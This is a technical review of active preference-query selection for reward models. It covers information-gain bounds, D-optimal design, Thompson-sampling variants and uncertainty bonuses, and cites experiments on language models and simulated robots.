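Real annotators may already have caused this kind of trouble for active selection. When Zhou and Biyik replaced their simulated annotators with a crowd of people, all five methods predicted the answers poorly, and none did better with active selection than with random queries. They suspect that the annotators wanted different things. Separate reward functions could capture those differences, but only with enough answers from each person or group.

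## What does the bound guarantee about a learner that asks the most uncertain questions?

The lower bound on information gain applies to each answer separately. Summing it over many answers limits how long a learner can stay uncertain, because the answers can't provide more information about the reward function than the learner lacked at the start. This guarantee assumes an exact posterior and annotators who follow the BTL model, so for a neural reward model it describes an ideal case.

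### A fixed budget of information

Suppose there are M candidate reward functions. The learner's entropy at the start, C, is at most ln M, and it equals ln M if all the candidates are equally likely. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information in n answers is the sum of their individual gains, each calculated given the answers before it. This holds even if the learner uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The total can't exceed the starting entropy, so

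expected gain from answer 1 + … + expected gain from answer n ≤ C

Now let the learner always ask the query whose reward difference Δ has the largest posterior variance, and write V₁ to Vₙ for these largest variances. Each gain is at least κ/2 times the variance, so

(κ/2) × E[V₁ + … + Vₙ] ≤ C

and the expected average of V₁ to Vₙ is at most 2C/(κn).

Take any one query in the pool. Its variance is never above the largest one, so its expected variance, averaged over the n rounds, is also at most 2C/(κn). A surprising answer can raise the variance, but the expected variance never rises from one round to the next. This follows from the law of total variance:

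Var(Δ) = E[Var(Δ | answer)] + Var(E[Δ | answer])

The last term can't be negative, so the variance that the learner expects to have after an answer is at most the variance it has now. A sequence that never rises ends at or below its average, which gives

expected Var(Δ) after n answers ≤ 2C/(κn)

With 1,024 equally likely candidates, C is 6.93 nats. The table shows what this guarantees for every query in the pool.

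| B | Largest expected variance after 1,000 answers | Answers that guarantee a variance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 7,800 |
| 8 | 41 | 414,000 |

The expected posterior variance is the expected squared error of the learner's best estimate of Δ. For B = 2, the root-mean-square error after 1,000 answers is therefore at most 0.36. For B = 8, the guarantee is nearly useless, since a quantity between −8 and 8 can't have a variance above 64 anyway.

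The same argument works for the choice probability P, using the bound 2 Var(P). A learner that always asks the query with the largest Var(P) brings every query's expected Var(P) to at most C/(2n). This limit doesn't contain κ, so it is the same however large the rewards are. After 1,000 answers it is 0.0035, a standard deviation of six percentage points. A learner that maximises information gain gets both guarantees, because its chosen query provides at least as much information gain as any other.

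### How much of this comes from choosing the queries?

A learner that picks queries at random from a pool of N gets nearly the same guarantee. Its expected gain in each round is at least κ/2 times the average variance over the pool, so the average expected variance after n answers is again at most 2C/(κn). But this limits only the average, and a single query could have a variance N times as large. Asking the most uncertain query gives the limit for each query separately. The budget argument is therefore a reason to expect active selection to leave fewer queries very uncertain, but it doesn't show that the learner will predict a typical pair any better.

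The bound can also be far above the true expected variance. In the example where Δ is +1 or −1, the bound is 0.71 after ten answers and 0.14 after 50, while the exact values are 0.18 and 0.0008. When only a few clearly different reward functions are possible, the learner identifies the right one exponentially fast, but the bound after n answers falls only as 1/n.

The guarantee applies to any query fixed in advance, but not to whichever query is most uncertain at the end. Suppose annotators care about either length or tone, with equal probability, and the learner doesn't know which direction they prefer. For a pair that differs in length, Δ is ±1 if they care about length and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.5. A pair that differs in tone has the same variance. If an answer reveals only which feature matters, one variance rises to 1 and the other falls to 0. Each pair's expected variance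 is still 0.5, but the larger of the two has doubled. A learner that stops after a randomly chosen round avoids this problem, because the bound on the average of V₁ to Vₙ then applies.

### Rewards with infinitely many candidates

If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, there are infinitely many possible weights, and ln M no longer gives a limit. Gouverneur and colleagues solve this by rounding the weights. In their bandit setting, Δ is β⟨x, θ⟩, and the query vector x and the weights θ each have length at most 1. They divide the possible weights into cells of radius ε. Learning the right cell takes at most about d ln(1 + 2/ε) nats, and each answer carries at most βε nats about the position inside the cell. Setting ε to d/(βn) limits the total information from n answers to

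C ≤ d ln(3 + 6βn/d)

With ten features and β = 2, the budget is 71 nats for 1,000 answers and 94 nats for 10,000. Because the budget grows so slowly, the guaranteed variance falls almost as fast as 1/n, from 1.35 to 0.18.

A normal approximation to the posterior gives a more precise picture. Let Δ have mean μ and variance v. In the Laplace approximation, an answer adds σ′(μ)xxᵀ to the Hessian matrix. The determinant of the matrix then grows by a factor of 1 + σ′(μ)v. Since the entropy of a normal distribution falls by half the logarithm of that factor,

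information gain ≈ ½ ln(1 + σ′(μ)v)

new variance of Δ ≈ v / (1 + σ′(μ)v)

The gain is thus half the logarithm of the factor by which the variance shrinks. Each answer adds σ′(μ) to 1/v. If the variance starts at 1 and the learner repeats the same query while the mean stays fixed, halving the variance takes four answers when the mean is 0, ten when it is 2 and 57 when it is 4.

When the variance v is small, the formula reduces to ½ × σ′(μ) × v, the approximation for narrow posteriors. For a normal posterior with mean 0 and variance 1, the full formula gives 0.112 nats, about a fifth more than the exact gain of 0.094.

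### Fisher information and optimal design

The statistical theory of experimental design is much older than reward models. It uses the Fisher information matrix, Σ σ′(Δᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ, which is the Hessian without the prior term. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of this matrix, and a G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any prediction.

For a normal posterior, maximising the determinant is the same as minimising the entropy. A learner that applies this rule one query at a time picks the query with the largest σ′(μ) × v, so D-optimal design, information gain and the slope-corrected variance give the same ranking. Always picking the query with the largest Var(Δ) is closer to G-optimal design.

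Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same design when every experiment has the same noise. For comparisons under the normal approximation, this design brings the variance of every Δ to at most d/(κn). With ten features, B = 2 and 1,000 answers, this limit is 0.095, about one-fourteenth of the limit from the budget argument. The budget argument's limit is looser here, but it holds without a normal posterior or a linear reward.

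Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested D-optimal selection on replies from three open language models, using two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. A small network learned rewards from numerical representations of the prompts and replies, and the selection rule used the network's last hidden layer as its features. Existing reward models, rather than people, labeled the pairs. In each round, the rule selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the researchers retrained the network afterward.

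The experiments compared eight rules, including predictive entropy and a batch version of BALD. The D-optimal rule and a variant that also counts the information in earlier answers did best at ranking unseen replies and picking good ones, and their results varied less over five runs. Both rules did better with smaller batches and when they could compare replies to different prompts. Comparing across prompts also helped the other rules in most cases, predictive entropy most of all.

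Finding the batch with the largest determinant is a hard combinatorial problem, so Shen and colleagues instead ranked pairs by the derivative of the determinant with respect to each pair's weight, calculated as if the batch contained every candidate. Each pair's score works out to the slope times the variance that Δ would have after annotators had labelled the whole pool. Two nearly identical pairs therefore get nearly identical scores, and both can end up in the batch. This may be one reason smaller batches worked better.

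### Choosing every query in advance

With a linear reward and a normal posterior, the variance of Δ depends on the answers only through the slopes σ′(Δᵢ). A learner that ignores the slopes can therefore plan all its queries before collecting any answers. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) recommend planning queries in advance because waiting for annotators after every query is impractical.

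Their method computes how often to ask each query, sends the whole batch to annotators and fits the reward model once. They measure success by simple regret, which is the most true reward lost on any prompt by choosing the reply that the learned model scores highest. They prove that simple regret falls roughly as d/√n and that no method can improve on this rate for every problem by more than logarithmic and constant factors.

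Those factors are enormous. With 16 features and 10,000 comparisons, the upper limit on the expected regret is 15.6 and the lower limit is 0.0003. The theorem assumes that the features and the weights have length at most 1, so the regret can never exceed 2. The upper limit drops below 2 only after about 900,000 comparisons. The theorem supports the rate at which regret falls, but engineers can't use it to decide how many labels to buy.

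Scheid and colleagues also show that planning can fail if the learner sees prompts one at a time and has to compare replies to the current prompt. If an adversary picks the prompts, no selection rule can guarantee small regret. The budget argument is similarly limited because it covers a query only if the learner could have asked it in every round.

### When only the order matters

Some learners don't need a small variance for every pair. If Δ is certain to lie between 2 and 6, its sign shows which reply is better, even though the size of the difference is uncertain. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) study a learner that only has to get the sign of Δ right for every pair in the pool.

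Their greedy rule uses a confidence interval for each Δ, a range that contains the true value with high probability. It asks the query whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero:

score = half the interval's width − |estimated Δ|

The paper compares the greedy rule with always asking the query with the widest interval. Suppose each of d pairs tests a separate weight, and the difference Δ is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a much smaller ε. Both rules need about 1/ε² answers to settle the close pair. The widest-interval rule also asks about that many questions on each of the other pairs, roughly d/ε² in total, while the greedy rule needs only d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 questions against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

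The advantage arises because the goal requires spending all the effort on close pairs. If ε were 0.01, the greedy rule would need about 10,000 answers to establish that annotators pick the better reply 50.25% of the time. Most people training a reward model wouldn't pay for that many answers. The rule never finishes on an exact tie, and the theory assumes there are none.

Zhao and Jun also present a slower algorithm whose guarantee depends on the specific problem. For every pair, they divide the variance of the estimated Δ by the square of the true Δ. The main term in the number of labels is proportional to the largest of these ratios under the best allocation of queries. They prove that no reliable method can improve on this term by more than a factor of 1/(8κ), ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is 1.2 for B = 2, 7 for B = 4 and 373 for B = 8.

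The full guarantee has other terms, including the size of an initial set of labels, which grows roughly as d²/κ. For the 100 artificial pairs with 15 features in the paper's own experiment, the formula gives more than three million initial labels. The experiment used 75, and this practical version still settled the signs of more pairs than five other methods did at budgets of about 10,000 and 20,000 labels, as judged by an approximate test.

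They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's public preference data, fitting a linear reward to features from a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward learned with the greedy rule predicted the recorded choices more accurately than those learned with the same five methods. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while choosing the pair whose estimated Δ was closest to zero started slowly and nearly caught up. When the learned rewards were used to pick replies from sets of eight, the greedy rule's picks also scored higher on two other reward models, but the advantage over D-optimal selection was small and some confidence intervals included zero.

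This approach's confidence intervals are valid only if the answers didn't influence the choice of queries, so the slower algorithm repeats all its chosen queries at the end. The greedy rule skips this step. If a Bayesian learner's prior and its model of the annotators are right, its posterior is correct however it chose the queries, so it doesn't need to repeat them.

### From information to regret

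A learner that has to perform well while it learns faces a different problem. In a bandit, the regret in each round is the expected payoff that the agent loses by not taking the best action. The information ratio compares this loss with what the agent learns:

information ratio = (expected regret)² / information gained about the best action

A small ratio means that an agent loses a lot only in rounds where it learns a lot. If the ratio never exceeds Γ, the regret in a round is at most √(Γ × gain). The gains add up to at most C, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal, so

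total regret over n rounds ≤ √(Γ × C × n)

The ratio Γ divides squared regret by information gain, so a lower bound on the gain helps bound Γ from above. If the squared regret is at most c Var(P) for some constant c, then a gain of at least 2 Var(P) implies Γ ≤ c/2.

Gouverneur and colleagues use this approach for an agent that follows Thompson sampling, which takes the best action under one draw from the posterior. They prove that

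Γ ≤ 4.5d/α²

To find α, take the largest ⟨x, θ⟩ that any action achieves for each possible list of weights, then take the smallest of these values. It is 1 if the weights always have length 1 and some action points in exactly the same direction. The limit doesn't depend on β, which sets the range of the reward differences. Combined with the rounding argument, it gives

total regret ≤ (3d/α) × √(n × ½ ln(3 + 6βn/d))

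With d = 10, α = 1 and β = 2, the average regret per round is at most 0.65 after 10,000 rounds and 0.079 after a million. Raising β to 10 increases the million-round bound only to 0.084. Most earlier bounds contained a factor of e^β, which grows about 3,000-fold over the same change in β. In 2019, Dong and colleagues proved a bound on the ratio only for β below 2, and Gouverneur and colleagues found that the 2019 paper's regret proof treats two different versions of the ratio as the same.

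This regret measures lost choice probability, though. Suppose the payoff is 1 when an annotator prefers the agent's reply to a fixed reference. A reply with a reward 4 above the reference's is preferred 98.2% of the time, and one with a reward 8 above it, 99.97%. Choosing the worse of the two adds less than 0.02 to the regret but lowers the reward by 4. The guarantee avoids the exponential factor because it doesn't require the agent to tell such replies apart.

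### Paying for information with reward

An agent can also include information in its objective. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that acts over several steps and learns from comparisons between whole trajectories. In each episode, it chooses the policy (the rule for picking actions) that maximises

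expected reward + (λ/2) × information gain

The constant λ sets how much reward a nat of information is worth. Suppose one policy has an expected reward of 7 and would yield 0.1 nats, and another has an expected reward of 6.9 and would yield 0.3 nats. The agent chooses the more informative policy when λ is above 0.5.

For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Qi and colleagues prove that total regret over T episodes grows no faster than H²√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors. For large environments, they replace the true environment with a simplified one that groups similar possibilities, much as Gouverneur and colleagues round the weights. They also give an approximate version of their algorithm that engineers can train with standard reinforcement-learning methods.

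The information term in their basic objective includes information from the annotator's answer, from the trajectories, from which the agent learns how the environment works, and from the reward at every step. The agent never sees those rewards, so the term can exceed the information the agent receives.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain enough

Other learners see a stream of pairs and decide for each one whether to ask a person. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2024) gives such a rule for trajectories. The learner draws pairs of reward functions from its current distribution and calculates the average absolute difference between their values of Δ. It asks only if this average is above a threshold ε.

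The budget argument shows why the number of questions stays limited. The average squared difference between two independent draws is 2 Var(Δ), and it is at least the square of the average absolute difference. Every question that the learner asks must therefore have a variance above ε²/2 and an information gain above κε²/4. Since the gains add up to at most C,

expected number of questions ≤ 4C / (κε²)

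With 1,024 candidate reward functions, B = 2 and ε = 0.5, an exact Bayesian learner would ask at most about 1,060 questions on average, even if it saw millions of pairs.

Wu and Sun prove a limit on the number of questions that also grows as 1/ε², but for linear rewards and without assuming that the prior is correct. Halving ε quadruples this limit and halves the part of their regret limit that comes from leaving pairs unasked. In this report's notation, the limit on questions also grows as d⁴/κ² or faster, and with ten steps worth up to one unit of reward each, 1/κ² alone is nearly 500 million.

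They also recommend comparing a trajectory from the newest policy with one from the previous policy. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy converges, so the learner gains little information from comparing them.

### When rewards cover a wide range

The weakest part of all the guarantees for Δ is the minimum slope κ, which is tiny when B is large. Sometimes a small slope really does make Δ hard to learn. In the earlier example, where Δ is either 9 or 11, any learner that can only compare those two items would need tens of thousands of answers to find out which value is right.

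A learner can need far fewer answers to compare two distant items if other items lie between them. Suppose a is 8 units better than b, and the learner wants to estimate this difference with a variance of 0.1. Under the normal approximation, n answers about a pair with difference Δ leave a variance of about 1/(nσ′(Δ)), so comparing a directly with b would take about 30,000 answers. If three other items divide the gap into four steps of 2 units, estimating each step and adding the results takes about 1,500 answers in total. The minimum slope is that of the most lopsided pair in the pool, so a learner that avoids such pairs can do much better than the guarantee.

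Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a related idea to train language models on fresh comparisons. They observe that many methods compare the current model's replies with those of a fixed, weaker model. As the current model improves, its replies win almost every time, so the comparisons no longer show which of its replies are best.

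Their algorithm trains the model against a fixed opponent for an interval, then uses the resulting model as the next opponent. To encourage exploration, it favours policies that might have a high probability of beating the opponent, whereas earlier methods favoured policies that might have a high reward.

The proof depends on keeping the opponent close. Let R be the largest possible difference between two rewards. If a reply is at most one unit better than the opponent's reply, then

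reward lost compared with the best reply ≤ 20R × choice probability lost

Here the choice probabilities are the probabilities of beating the opponent's reply. With R = 10, the conversion factor is 200, while 1/κ is about 22,000. The number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal policy then grows as a power of R instead of exponentially with R.

To avoid the exponential factor, engineers have to train the model over several intervals and collect new labels in each one, so they can't just reuse a fixed data set. Chen and colleagues also guarantee only that the final policy gets nearly the highest possible reward, whereas the budget argument guarantees an accurate reward difference for every pair.

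## Should the learner seek information about every reward, or only about the best options?

Often a reward model only has to pick the best of several replies, and some information about rewards doesn't help with that. Suppose a prompt has three replies, a, b and c, and the learner fixes r(a) at zero. Its posterior for r(b) is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so b is equally likely to be better or worse than a. Its posterior for r(c) is normal with mean −4 and standard deviation 1, so c is almost certainly the worst.

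A learner that picks the query with the largest Var(Δ) starts with c, because the variance is 1 for c and 0.25 for b. But c nearly always loses, so under the normal approximation each answer adds only about 0.018 to the inverse of the variance. If the mean stays near −4, the learner needs about 170 answers about c to reduce the variance to 0.25 before switching to b. If b's reward is close to a's, 170 answers about b would have cut the standard deviation of r(b) from 0.5 to about 0.15.

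Information gain accounts for the lopsidedness and would start with b in this case. It can still favour a useless query if the answer about the poor reply is less predictable. Let r(b) be +0.5 or −0.5, and r(c) be −1 or −5, with equal probability. Comparing a with b yields 0.030 nats, and comparing a with c yields 0.090. But c is worse than a in both cases, so the answer about c can't change which reply the learner picks, whereas one answer about b raises the expected reward of the learner's pick by 0.06.

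### Asking about the difference between good policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a selection rule for this problem in agents that act over many steps. In the paper's introductory example, a robot can take four steps through a grid to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two policies could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. Asking the person to rate those two items is enough, whereas a learner trying to estimate every reward would ask about all four.

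Lindner and colleagues' method first draws several reward functions from the posterior and computes a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies whose difference in return (total reward) is most uncertain, and asks the query with the largest information gain about that difference. They decided against measuring information about which policy is best, because the learner would have to track a distribution over all possible policies. Knowing which policy is best also matters little when the top policies have nearly the same return.

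The normal approximation shows how this score relates to ordinary information gain. Write D for the difference in return between the two policies, and ρ for the posterior correlation between D and the query's reward difference Δ. For a narrow posterior,

information gain about D ≈ ρ² × information gain about the reward function

In the first three-reply example, D is r(b) − r(a). Comparing a with c gives no information about D, because ρ = 0. For b and c, ρ² = 0.2, so a fifth of the information from comparing them is about D.

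A useful query doesn't have to contain a good option, though. Suppose a is slightly more formal than b, and the learner doesn't know whether people like formality, so r(a) − r(b) is +0.5 or −0.5. Two bad replies differ much more in formality, so their reward difference is +3 or −3, with the same sign as r(a) − r(b). Comparing a with b yields 0.030 nats of information, while comparing the two bad replies yields 0.50 nats, all of it about which of a and b is better.

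Lindner and colleagues tested their method only with simulated answers. In two tasks, a swimming robot and a four-legged robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could ask for ratings of 20 short clips. The table gives the regret, the return lost compared with a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the learner chose its queries | Swimmer | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
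| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about the difference in return, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries along the whole corridor. The decision-focused learner began with clips near the starting point and moved on as its policy improved. Its reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall.

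The advantage was less consistent when the answers were comparisons. With 1,400 comparisons and a neural reward model, the method did better on average over eight control tasks, with only five runs per task. It was clearly better on a one-legged hopper, about even on a two-legged walker, and worse than random selection on a running cheetah. In a simple driving task with comparisons of whole trajectories, its lead over ordinary information gain was small.

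It also needed about 80 hours of GPU time in the eight tasks, compared with 20 for the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward model learned this way may generalise poorly to other environments, where different policies could be candidates for the best.

### Comparing two likely winners

A less demanding approach is to compare two replies that each have a good chance of being the best. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, developed such a method for an agent that repeatedly shows a user two items and tries to show poor ones as rarely as possible. The agent keeps a separate posterior for the win probability of every pair. It draws one value for each pair and picks the item that beats the most others. It then draws new values and picks the item with the highest probability of beating the first. It uses confidence limits to rule out items that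 are unlikely to be the overall winner, and rivals that almost certainly beat the first item.

Keeping separate win probabilities is impractical for language models, since 100 replies to one prompt form 4,950 pairs. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used a simpler version that relies on a posterior over reward functions:

1. Draw one reward function and take the reply that it scores highest.
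2. Draw another reward function and take its highest-scoring reply.
3. If both draws give the same reply, repeat step 2 up to 30 times, then use a random reply.

In the three-reply example, a and b are nearly equally likely to have the highest reward in each draw, and c almost never does, so the learner compares a with b.

Wu and Liu's agent can compare an item with itself, which adds no regret if the item is the best. Such a query is useless for collecting reward model data, so the later version requires two different replies.

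Double Thompson sampling doesn't account for the size of the difference between rewards. If r(b) were +0.01 or −0.01, a and b would still each have the highest reward in half the draws. The learner would keep comparing them, even though each answer would give only about 0.00001 nats of information and choosing the worse option would lose almost no reward.

In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) choose both the prompt and the replies. They estimate each reply's probability of beating a random reply, with upper and lower confidence limits. A prompt's score is the highest upper limit among its replies minus the highest lower limit.

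For example, suppose the lower and upper limits are 0.6 and 0.9 for one reply and 0.1 and 0.5 for another. The prompt's score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the poor reply's wider interval doesn't affect it. The learner then compares the reply with the highest upper limit to a random one. This works for small sets of options, but for a language model the random reply would be a random string of words, which would lose to any sensible reply. Mehta and colleagues therefore use a modified version for language models that estimates uncertainty with dropout.

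### Finding the best policy

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) extends double sampling to learners that don't know how their environment works. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, keeps one posterior over reward functions and another over the environment's behaviour. In each episode, the learner draws twice from both posteriors, computes the best policy for each draw and runs each policy once. A rater compares the two trajectories, and the learner updates its posteriors. At the end, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward function and environment.

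*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already used this cycle of sampling, running and comparing. The newer algorithm has a different goal. It is judged only by the quality of its final policy, so poor trajectories during learning are not penalized. An agent penalized for every poor trajectory soon stops testing policies that look slightly worse, even if a few more tests might show that one of them is better. According to *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026), algorithms designed to limit regret during learning are known to be suboptimal for finding the best policy.

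Agnihotri and colleagues also let the learner start from old comparisons made by an imperfect rater. One number, β, describes how consistently the rater chooses, and another, λ, describes how close the rater's own reward weights are to the true ones. More answers average out the inconsistency, but even unlimited answers from one rater would reveal only that rater's weights. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's regret bound, which falls to zero as episodes accumulate.

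The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute, so the practical version produces approximate draws by refitting the model. For each draw, it leaves out each new answer with probability 25% and each old answer with probability 40%, shifts the prior at random, and fits the model to the remaining answers. Two refits give the two reward functions for the next comparison.

In two small control problems, this version had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling and another algorithm. It also obtained higher predicted rewards than Dueling Posterior Sampling on the image-generation prompts shown in the paper. Both algorithms sample two policies and compare the results, so the improvement probably comes mostly from other parts, such as the model of the rater. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how to choose comparisons. The learner also needs β and λ as inputs, although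 the paper describes a way to estimate them.

### The 2024 language-model experiments

Dwaracherla and colleagues ran an early direct test of the two goals on language models, using Gemini Nano, a small Google model. For each prompt from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, Nano generated 100 replies, and the learner chose two. The learner sent queries in batches of 32 and updated its reward model after each batch, using at most the latest 3,200 answers.

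A simulated rater, not people, answered the queries. It was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data, and it agreed with about 75% of the human choices in held-out data. Its answers followed the BTL model and were quite noisy. Two answers to the same query matched 62% of the time on average, about as often as they would if the better reply always had a 75% chance of being chosen.

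The researchers compared four ways of choosing the two replies:

| Method | How it picks two replies | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Samples two from Nano at random | Nothing |
| Boltzmann | Favours replies with high predicted reward | One reward model |
| Infomax | Takes the pair with the largest Var(P) | An ensemble |
| Double Thompson sampling | Takes the favourites of two sampled reward models | An ensemble |

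The ensemble consisted of ten small networks on top of Nano's frozen features. Infomax drew 30 samples from it and computed the variance of the choice probability P for all 4,950 pairs. (The printed algorithm leaves out the exponentials when it turns rewards into probabilities. This looks like a slip, since the training loss includes them.)

To test a reward model, the researchers had Nano write 100 replies to each of 2,048 unseen prompts and had the reward model pick the best reply to each. The win rate was the rater's average probability of preferring that reply to a single ordinary reply from Nano. Averaged over five runs, double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 queries, it reached the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000.

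Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept seeking information even when that information didn't help find good replies. For example, it could keep refining its reward estimate for a reply that earlier answers had already shown to be poor.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Infomax picks the largest of 4,950 noisy variance estimates, which is likely to be an overestimate. Accuracy also matters in the test only among the best of 100 replies, which are the ones double Thompson sampling asks about. Measuring how well each reward model predicted choices between ordinary replies would have shown whether infomax had learned more about them.

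The comparison with Boltzmann sampling is more informative about the value of uncertainty estimates. Boltzmann sampling also focused on the best options, since it worked best at low temperatures, where it nearly always picks the replies with the highest predicted rewards. Double Thompson sampling still did much better. More accurate average predictions are unlikely to explain the gap, because the ensemble and the single network predicted individual answers about equally well.

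One example shows how the uncertainty can help. The rater preferred one reply to another 57.5% of the time. At some points the ensemble's average prediction favoured the wrong reply, but its uncertainty range still included the right answer, and after 40,000 queries the average favoured the correct reply. Boltzmann sampling ended up with the wrong preference.

Dwaracherla and colleagues also speculated that the savings might grow to several orders of magnitude with billions of interactions, and that superhuman creativity might arrive decades sooner as a result. Their results give little support for this, because every win-rate curve levelled off within the experiment. They attribute the levelling off to the limited capacity of the reward models. Google DeepMind published another study on the subject in 2026.

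### Does only the best reply matter?

Zhao and Jun object that a reward model has to do more than identify the best reply. A model that ranks the best of three replies first has zero regret on that prompt, even if it orders the other two incorrectly.

The objection matters for RLHF because training changes the probability of every reply. With the usual KL penalty at strength 1, the ideal trained model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose replies a, b and c start out equally likely, and a and b both have a reward of 0. The trained model writes c 16% of the time if r(c) is −1, but 0.3% of the time if r(c) is −5. The answer about c is therefore useful here, even though it was useless for picking one reply.

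Double Thompson sampling provides some protection against errors about poor replies. If the sampled reward functions overrate a bad reply, it ranks near the top and the learner asks about it. If they all underrate a good reply, the learner rarely asks about it and may never discover the mistake.

More recent results suggest that deliberately including a poor reply can help. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared selection rules on replies from 30 open-weight language models, with a large language model as the judge. They introduced two rules for choosing pairs of replies that differ widely in quality. One draws reward functions from the posterior, as double Thompson sampling does, but pairs a reply that scores highest with one that scores lowest. Averaged over four data sets, both rules beat infomax and double Thompson sampling, whether the data were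 used to train reward models or to fine-tune language models directly.

This seems to conflict with the BTL analysis, in which a comparison with a predictable answer carries little information. The reason may be that Melikidze and colleagues judged each finished data set by training a new model on it, and the pairs that best narrow one learner's posterior aren't necessarily the best training examples for another model.

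### Producing trajectories to compare

A language model can write 100 replies to any prompt, but people can compare a robot's movements only after it has made them. If the robot never opens a door, nobody can say whether they like how it opens doors. The learner therefore has to influence what the robot does as well as choose which clips to show people.

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for actions whose reward is uncertain. They train an ensemble of three reward models, and at each step t the agent receives

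total reward = ensemble mean + βₜ × ensemble standard deviation

with βₜ = 0.05 × (1 − ρ)ᵗ. Here βₜ is the weight of the bonus, not the annotators' consistency, and ρ is its rate of decay. With ρ = 0.0001, the weight halves about every 6,900 steps.

Suppose a familiar action has a mean reward of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new action has a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.6. At the start, their total rewards are 0.305 and 0.310, so the agent prefers the new action. Once the weight halves, the totals are 0.3025 and 0.295, so the agent prefers the familiar action.

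The researchers tested the bonus on simulated robot-arm tasks, where a program answered the queries without error. They added it to two existing algorithms, PrefPPO for the button task and PEBBLE for the others. The table shows success rates at the end of training, averaged over five runs, for the smaller of the two query budgets on each task.

| Task | Queries | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
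| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Close a door | 500 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Close a window | 500 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Press a button | 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

On all seven tasks, the agent with the bonus did at least as well with this budget as the agent without the bonus did with twice as many queries. This consistency is encouraging, but the differences on individual tasks are uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was as high as 0.45, and a result of 0.80 may mean that four runs succeeded and one failed. The reported results are also the best ones found when tuning the decay rate ρ, which favours the bonus somewhat.

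Three other bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and don't depend on human preferences, also sped up learning, so some of the benefit seems to come from more varied behaviour. But the bonus for reward uncertainty sped up learning more than the other three on every task, and on the door-opening task the learned reward was closer to the true one with this bonus than with none.

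The bound on information gain only partly supports such a bonus, because the bound depends on the variance of the difference between two returns, while the bonus measures uncertainty about single steps of one trajectory. How informative an uncertain trajectory is depends on the trajectory it is compared with, as the table shows for a clip whose return is +2 or −2 with equal probability.

| Partner's return | Var(Δ) | Information gain (nats) |
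|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0 | 4 | 0.328 |
| Known to be 8 | 4 | 0.0008 |
| +2 or −2, independent of the first clip | 8 | 0.302 |
| +2 or −2, always equal to the first clip | 0 | 0 |

In the table, the best clip to compare with the new one is a familiar clip whose return is close to the new clip's average. Using a second uncertain clip instead doubles Var(Δ) if the two are independent, but it slightly lowers the information gain, because half the time the returns are equal and both answers are equally likely. If both clips contain the same unfamiliar movement, as can easily happen when they come from the same exploring agent, the covariance term can reduce Var(Δ) to zero.

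A learner can put a lower bound on Var(Δ) without estimating the covariance, because Var(Δ) is never less than the square of the difference between the two returns' standard deviations. If the new clip's return has a standard deviation of 2 and the partner's has one of 0.5, Var(Δ) is at least 1.5² = 2.25 whatever their correlation. The lower bound on information gain then applies, provided that Δ stays within a moderate range.

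Adding up the bonuses along a trajectory can also exaggerate the uncertainty of its return. Suppose the reward at each of 50 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviations add up to 5, but if the errors at different steps are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the return is only about 0.7. The two are equal only if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that each reward model overrates every step or underrates every step.

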